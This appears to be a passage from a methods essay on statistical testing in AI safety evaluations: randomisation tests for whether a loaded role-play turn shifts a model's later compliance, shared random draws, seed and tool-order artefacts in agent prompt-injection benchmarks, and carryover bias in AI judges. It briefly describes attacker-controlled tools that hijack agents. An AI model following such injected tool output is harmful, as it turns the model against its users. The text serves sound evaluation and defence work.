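The first is Fisher's sharp null, if we imagine that U is fixed at random before the tester assigns the messages. In *What is a randomization test?*, Zhang and Zhao (2022) distinguish natural randomness in the potential outcomes from the randomness that experimenters and analysts add. A randomisation test uses only the second kind. It is valid for any fixed set of potential outcomes, so it is valid whichever set occurs.

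This keeps the theory valid, but only for a hypothesis that is almost certainly false. The loaded and neutral messages contain different words, which will shift the probabilities of later tokens at least slightly, so some draws will give different answers. Most testers are interested in the second hypothesis, that the loaded turn doesn't change any conversation's probability of ending in compliance.

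Even the second hypothesis can fail for trivial reasons. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, repeatedly asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked about "R.A. Fisher". The model answered yes 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% with them, across 168,700 answers to each question. The paper words the second question in two ways, one of which also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole difference. About 210 answers to each question would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

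One solution is to write several harmless variants of a question, estimate the rate of yes answers for each, and reject the null hypothesis only if the new question's rate is far from all of them. A carryover experiment could do the same with several neutral turns, such as requests about the weather, a recipe and a train timetable. If compliance ranges from 40% to 48% across the neutral turns, a rate of 47% after a role-play request is not evidence that the role-play matters. Each neutral turn needs enough conversations, because a noisy estimate can fall close to the rate after the role-play request by chance and hide a real effect.

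### Why the test stays exact

Suppose the joint distribution of all the scores is the same whichever conversations get the loaded turn. Then, even after the tester sees the scores, each possible assignment of the loaded turn to conversations is exactly as likely as it was in the original draw.

For any particular list of scores y, the actual assignment is therefore one random draw among those that Fisher's test compares, so:

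P(p-value ≤ 0.05 | Y = y) ≤ 0.05

Averaging over every list of scores that the model might have produced gives:

P(p-value ≤ 0.05) = Σ P(Y = y) × P(p-value ≤ 0.05 | Y = y) ≤ 0.05

Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, give this argument for units sampled from a population, without requiring fixed potential outcomes. A p-value of 1/70 from eight conversations is therefore as strong evidence as it would be if outcomes were fixed, but the conclusion is that the loaded turn changed the chance of compliance in at least one conversation.

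The second hypothesis guarantees the condition about the joint distribution only if the random draws in different conversations are independent. Suppose a tester uses one seed for the whole loaded arm and another for the whole neutral arm. In the extreme case, all conversations with the same seed end the same way, with a 50% chance of compliance. In a quarter of experiments, the model will then comply in every loaded conversation and refuse in every neutral one. With four conversations per arm, the p-value in those experiments is 1/70, so the false-positive rate is 25% instead of 5%.

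Running the arms on different servers or at different times of day could cause the same problem. The tester should give each conversation its own seed and run the conversations from both arms in random order on the same servers.

Neyman's difference in means is also unbiased for the average of pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0), because the earlier proof still holds after averaging over the model's draws. If the draws are independent, his variance estimate is too large on average by only the variance of those differences in probability, divided by n. The variance estimate is therefore right on average when every conversation has a 50% chance of compliance after either message, even though two independent runs would disagree half of the time. If the probabilities after the two messages are equal only on average across conversations, Fisher's test again relies on large samples, and the studentised version is safer.

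### Giving two runs the same luck

A tester who replays a conversation with both messages can reduce the noise by making the two runs share their random draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, do this for two models answering the same question. Their sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

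next token = the t with the largest value of log D(t) + U(t)

D(t) is the token's probability, and U(t) comes from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the sampler pick each token with probability D(t). Each run on its own therefore samples tokens as usual. Two runs with the same U values and probabilities pick the same token.

Suppose a one-word answer shows compliance with probability 0.5 after the neutral turn and 0.6 after the loaded one. With separate draws, the two runs disagree half of the time, and the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.49. With shared draws, they disagree only 10% of the time, always because the loaded run complied and the neutral one refused, and the variance is 0.09. The average difference is 0.10 either way, but the tester needs less than a fifth as many pairs. In general:

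variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of the scores under shared draws

Sharing random draws therefore helps whenever the draws tend to move both scores in the same direction. In a comparison of two small Llama models on computer science questions, sharing gave an equally accurate estimate with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, but there was no reduction for very different ones.

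The method extends naturally from its original use to comparing one model after two histories. In the replay example, compliance rises from 50% to 55%. If every conversation has exactly those chances, the tester needs about 1,560 pairs of runs when the two runs in each pair use separate random draws, but only about 150 if sharing the draws works perfectly.

Sharing random numbers between runs will rarely work perfectly in long replies. Once two replies differ by one token, the shared numbers apply to different text. The proofs that sharing reduces the variance cover only single-token answers, although the method also saved samples in maths and coding tests. The loaded and neutral turns will usually get replies of different lengths, so the tester should restart the shared draws at the target question. The method requires control of the sampler, which outside testers of commercial models often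 lack.

What would have happened under the same random draws depends on the sampler. Suppose the chance of compliance is 50% after either the neutral or the loaded turn. One sampler could choose compliance whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5, so the loaded turn would never change the answer. Another could choose compliance below 0.5 after the neutral turn and above 0.5 after the loaded turn, so the answer would always change. Both give the right probabilities. The Gumbel sampler excludes the second rule, because raising the probability of the token it picked cannot make it pick a different one. This is a sensible convention, but the number of conversations in which the loaded turn changes the answer still depends partly on the sampler, while the average effect does not.

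The same ambiguity affects rankings based on how often one model's answer beats another's. In a ranking by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters tied for first with a compressed copy of itself when the models used separate random draws, but came first alone when they shared the same draws.

### When a rerun agrees but the result is an artefact

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) shows why it isn't enough to eliminate randomness by fixing every seed and using a deterministic server. Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open models on 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, a test in which an AI agent has two harmless tools and one tool controlled by an attacker. The verdict in each case is whether the attack succeeded.

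In the benchmark's code, the order of the tool list depends on the hash seed, a random number that Python generates when it starts. The seed is unrelated to the agent or the attack. The results below are for the agent based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Difference between two runs | Verdicts that changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (a plain rerun) | 0% | Unchanged |
| Hash seed | 14.2% on average, 17.0% at most | Within a range of 5.0 points |
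| Tool list sorted instead of reverse-sorted | 23% | 48.2% instead of 29.5% |

Most of the seed's effect doesn't show in the success rate, because changing the seed made some attacks succeed and others fail, and these changes largely cancelled out. Attacks on another agent, based on Gemma 3 27B, succeeded 8.2% of the time with each of two seeds, although 7% of the verdicts changed. The tool order accounts for all of the seed's effect. Across the seven agents, no verdict differed in the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to produce the same order.

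Sorting the list makes the order constant but introduces a bias. The names of the attacker's tools start with capital letters, which sort before lower-case letters, so the attacker's tool always comes first. Every rerun would reproduce the 48.2% rate, but that rate depends on the tools' names. A carryover experiment could have the same problem if, for example, the loaded and neutral arms listed an agent's tools in different orders.

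When the server isn't deterministic, the tester needs a baseline from rerunning the test with nothing changed. Through commercial interfaces, such reruns changed 13.8% of verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, so the researchers could not isolate the seed's influence. Disagreement above this baseline is evidence that the seed has an effect, but the seed can have an effect even when disagreement stays at the baseline. For example, if a case succeeds 50% of the time under one seed and 60% under another, runs with different seeds disagree 50% of the time, as often as two runs with the first seed. To detect such an effect, the tester has to compare success rates over repeated runs.

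To test a defence against the attacks, Bounite and Iklassov replace the accidental order of the tools with a separate shuffle for each case, determined by a random key that the evaluator draws. With six keys for the defended agent and six others for the undefended one, there are 12 average success rates and 924 ways to divide them into two groups of six. If the defence does nothing, all 924 divisions are equally likely, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002. The test treats each run of 400 cases as one unit, so it doesn't assume that the cases are independent.

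Another test uses the same keys in both arms and randomly flips the sign of each key's difference between the arms. This removes the chance difference between two sets of keys, but the null hypothesis must then be that the differences are independent and symmetric around zero. On a deterministic server, a defence that changed no verdict would give a difference of exactly zero for every key. In a preplanned comparison, repeating the user's task after every tool result lowered the Llama agent's success rate under all eight keys, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016 after correction for two tests). Single runs with two hash seeds had given reductions of 4.5 and 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from the seed's influence.

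A tester could apply either test to carryover by replacing the defended and undefended arms with loaded and neutral histories. The tester should shuffle only things with no meaningful order, such as tools, because the order of the turns is part of what is being studied. In a different benchmark, two copies of the same server software with identical settings gave different verdicts in 116 of 397 cases, which is a strong reason not to run each arm on its own copy.

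### More repeats or more conversations

Repeating the target question shows how much of the variation comes from the model's randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts, which for conversations are:

total variance = variance of pᵢ between conversations (B) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) within them (W)

Suppose the n conversations in an arm are sampled from a larger population, and the tester asks the target question K times in each and averages the answers. The variance of the arm's mean is then (B + W/K)/n. In Miller's illustration with evenly spread chances, B is 0.083 and W is 0.167. With these values, detecting a five-point shift requires the following numbers.

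| Answers per conversation | Conversations per arm | Target answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 2 | 1,047 | 2,094 |
| 4 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 10 | 628 | 6,280 |
| Unlimited | 523 | Unlimited |

If a new conversation costs no more than a repeat, the tester should always start a new one. Repeats are worthwhile when the history is expensive to produce. If C is the cost of the history and c the cost of one more answer, the cheapest choice is about:

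K = √[(W/B) × (C/c)]

A five-turn conversation needs four replies before the target answer. If every reply takes the same amount of compute, the best K is √(2 × 4), or about three, which cuts the total from 7,850 replies per arm to about 6,100. With 50 turns, the best K is about ten, and the total per arm falls from 78,500 replies to about 37,000.

A small pilot can estimate both W and B. The tester asks the target question twice in each conversation, and W is half the share of conversations in which the two answers disagree. If 20% disagree and overall compliance is 50%, W is 0.10 and B is 0.15, so repeats help less than in Miller's illustration. If the answers never disagree, repeats add expense without making the test more precise.

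Repeating only the target question leaves out some of the model's randomness, because every repeat shares the same randomly sampled reply to the loaded turn. To average over that reply too, the tester has to rerun the conversation from the loaded turn. Other choices, such as the wording of the prompt, also add variance, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes prompt wording as a separate component. Even a thousand repeats of one role-play request don't show whether the result holds for other role-play requests.

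Repeats help more in a replay, where each conversation gets both messages. B is then the variance of the individual effects, pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0), which may be small even when compliance varies greatly between topics. Likewise, when Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the noise from repeated answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference was 11 points without pairing or repeats, 8 points with either, and 2 to 4 points with both.

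A tester who cares only about the replayed conversations can ignore B and just run more repeats. When conclusions are meant to apply beyond those conversations, Wang criticises evaluations that report only how much the average varies from run to run, because this does not account at all for the choice of questions.

### A judge influenced by its earlier verdicts

The measurement can also have carryover. To save money, a tester might give an AI judge 30 answers in one prompt and ask for 30 verdicts. The judge then writes each verdict with its earlier verdicts in context.

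Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came just after an acceptance. At most 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap may arise because an accepted proposal is probably a good one, which leaves slightly worse ones for the rest of the batch. In a statistical model that gives each proposal its own quality, accepting one proposal still makes accepting the next less likely for all three judges. The influence lasted one verdict for Gemini and up to three for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

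The judges were also stricter in some batches than in others. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in a typical batch would have a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. A tester who put all the loaded answers in one batch and all the neutral answers in another could easily mistake a difference between the batches for an effect of the loaded turn.

Shuffling the answers without regard to their arm, and hiding the histories from the judge, keeps Fisher's test exact. The verdicts still depend on each other, but their joint distribution doesn't depend on the assignment if the loaded turn has no effect on the answers. The estimated effect is less reliable, because if loaded answers comply more often, they also change the verdicts on the neutral answers that follow them, which is interference between conversations.

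Li and Ding raise a further objection to shuffling and averaging. They define a group's quality as the average of its items' log-odds of acceptance, and show that two groups of equal quality can have different acceptance rates. If one group's items have acceptance chances of 8% and 82%, and the other's are all 38%, the average log-odds are about the same, but the first group's acceptance rate is 45%. In a simulation with groups like these, a test based on average rates found a difference in 18% of experiments with 30 batches and 55% with 150. This is a false positive only if the tester cares about log-odds. For a safety tester who wants to know how often a model complies, 45% is worse than 38%.

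A judge can also see earlier scores in its prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes checking for their influence by inserting a randomly chosen earlier score and comparing the new score with one given without it. The simplest protection is to judge every answer in a fresh context with no earlier scores. The tester must then pay to process the grading instructions again for each answer, but one conversation's verdict can no longer affect another's.
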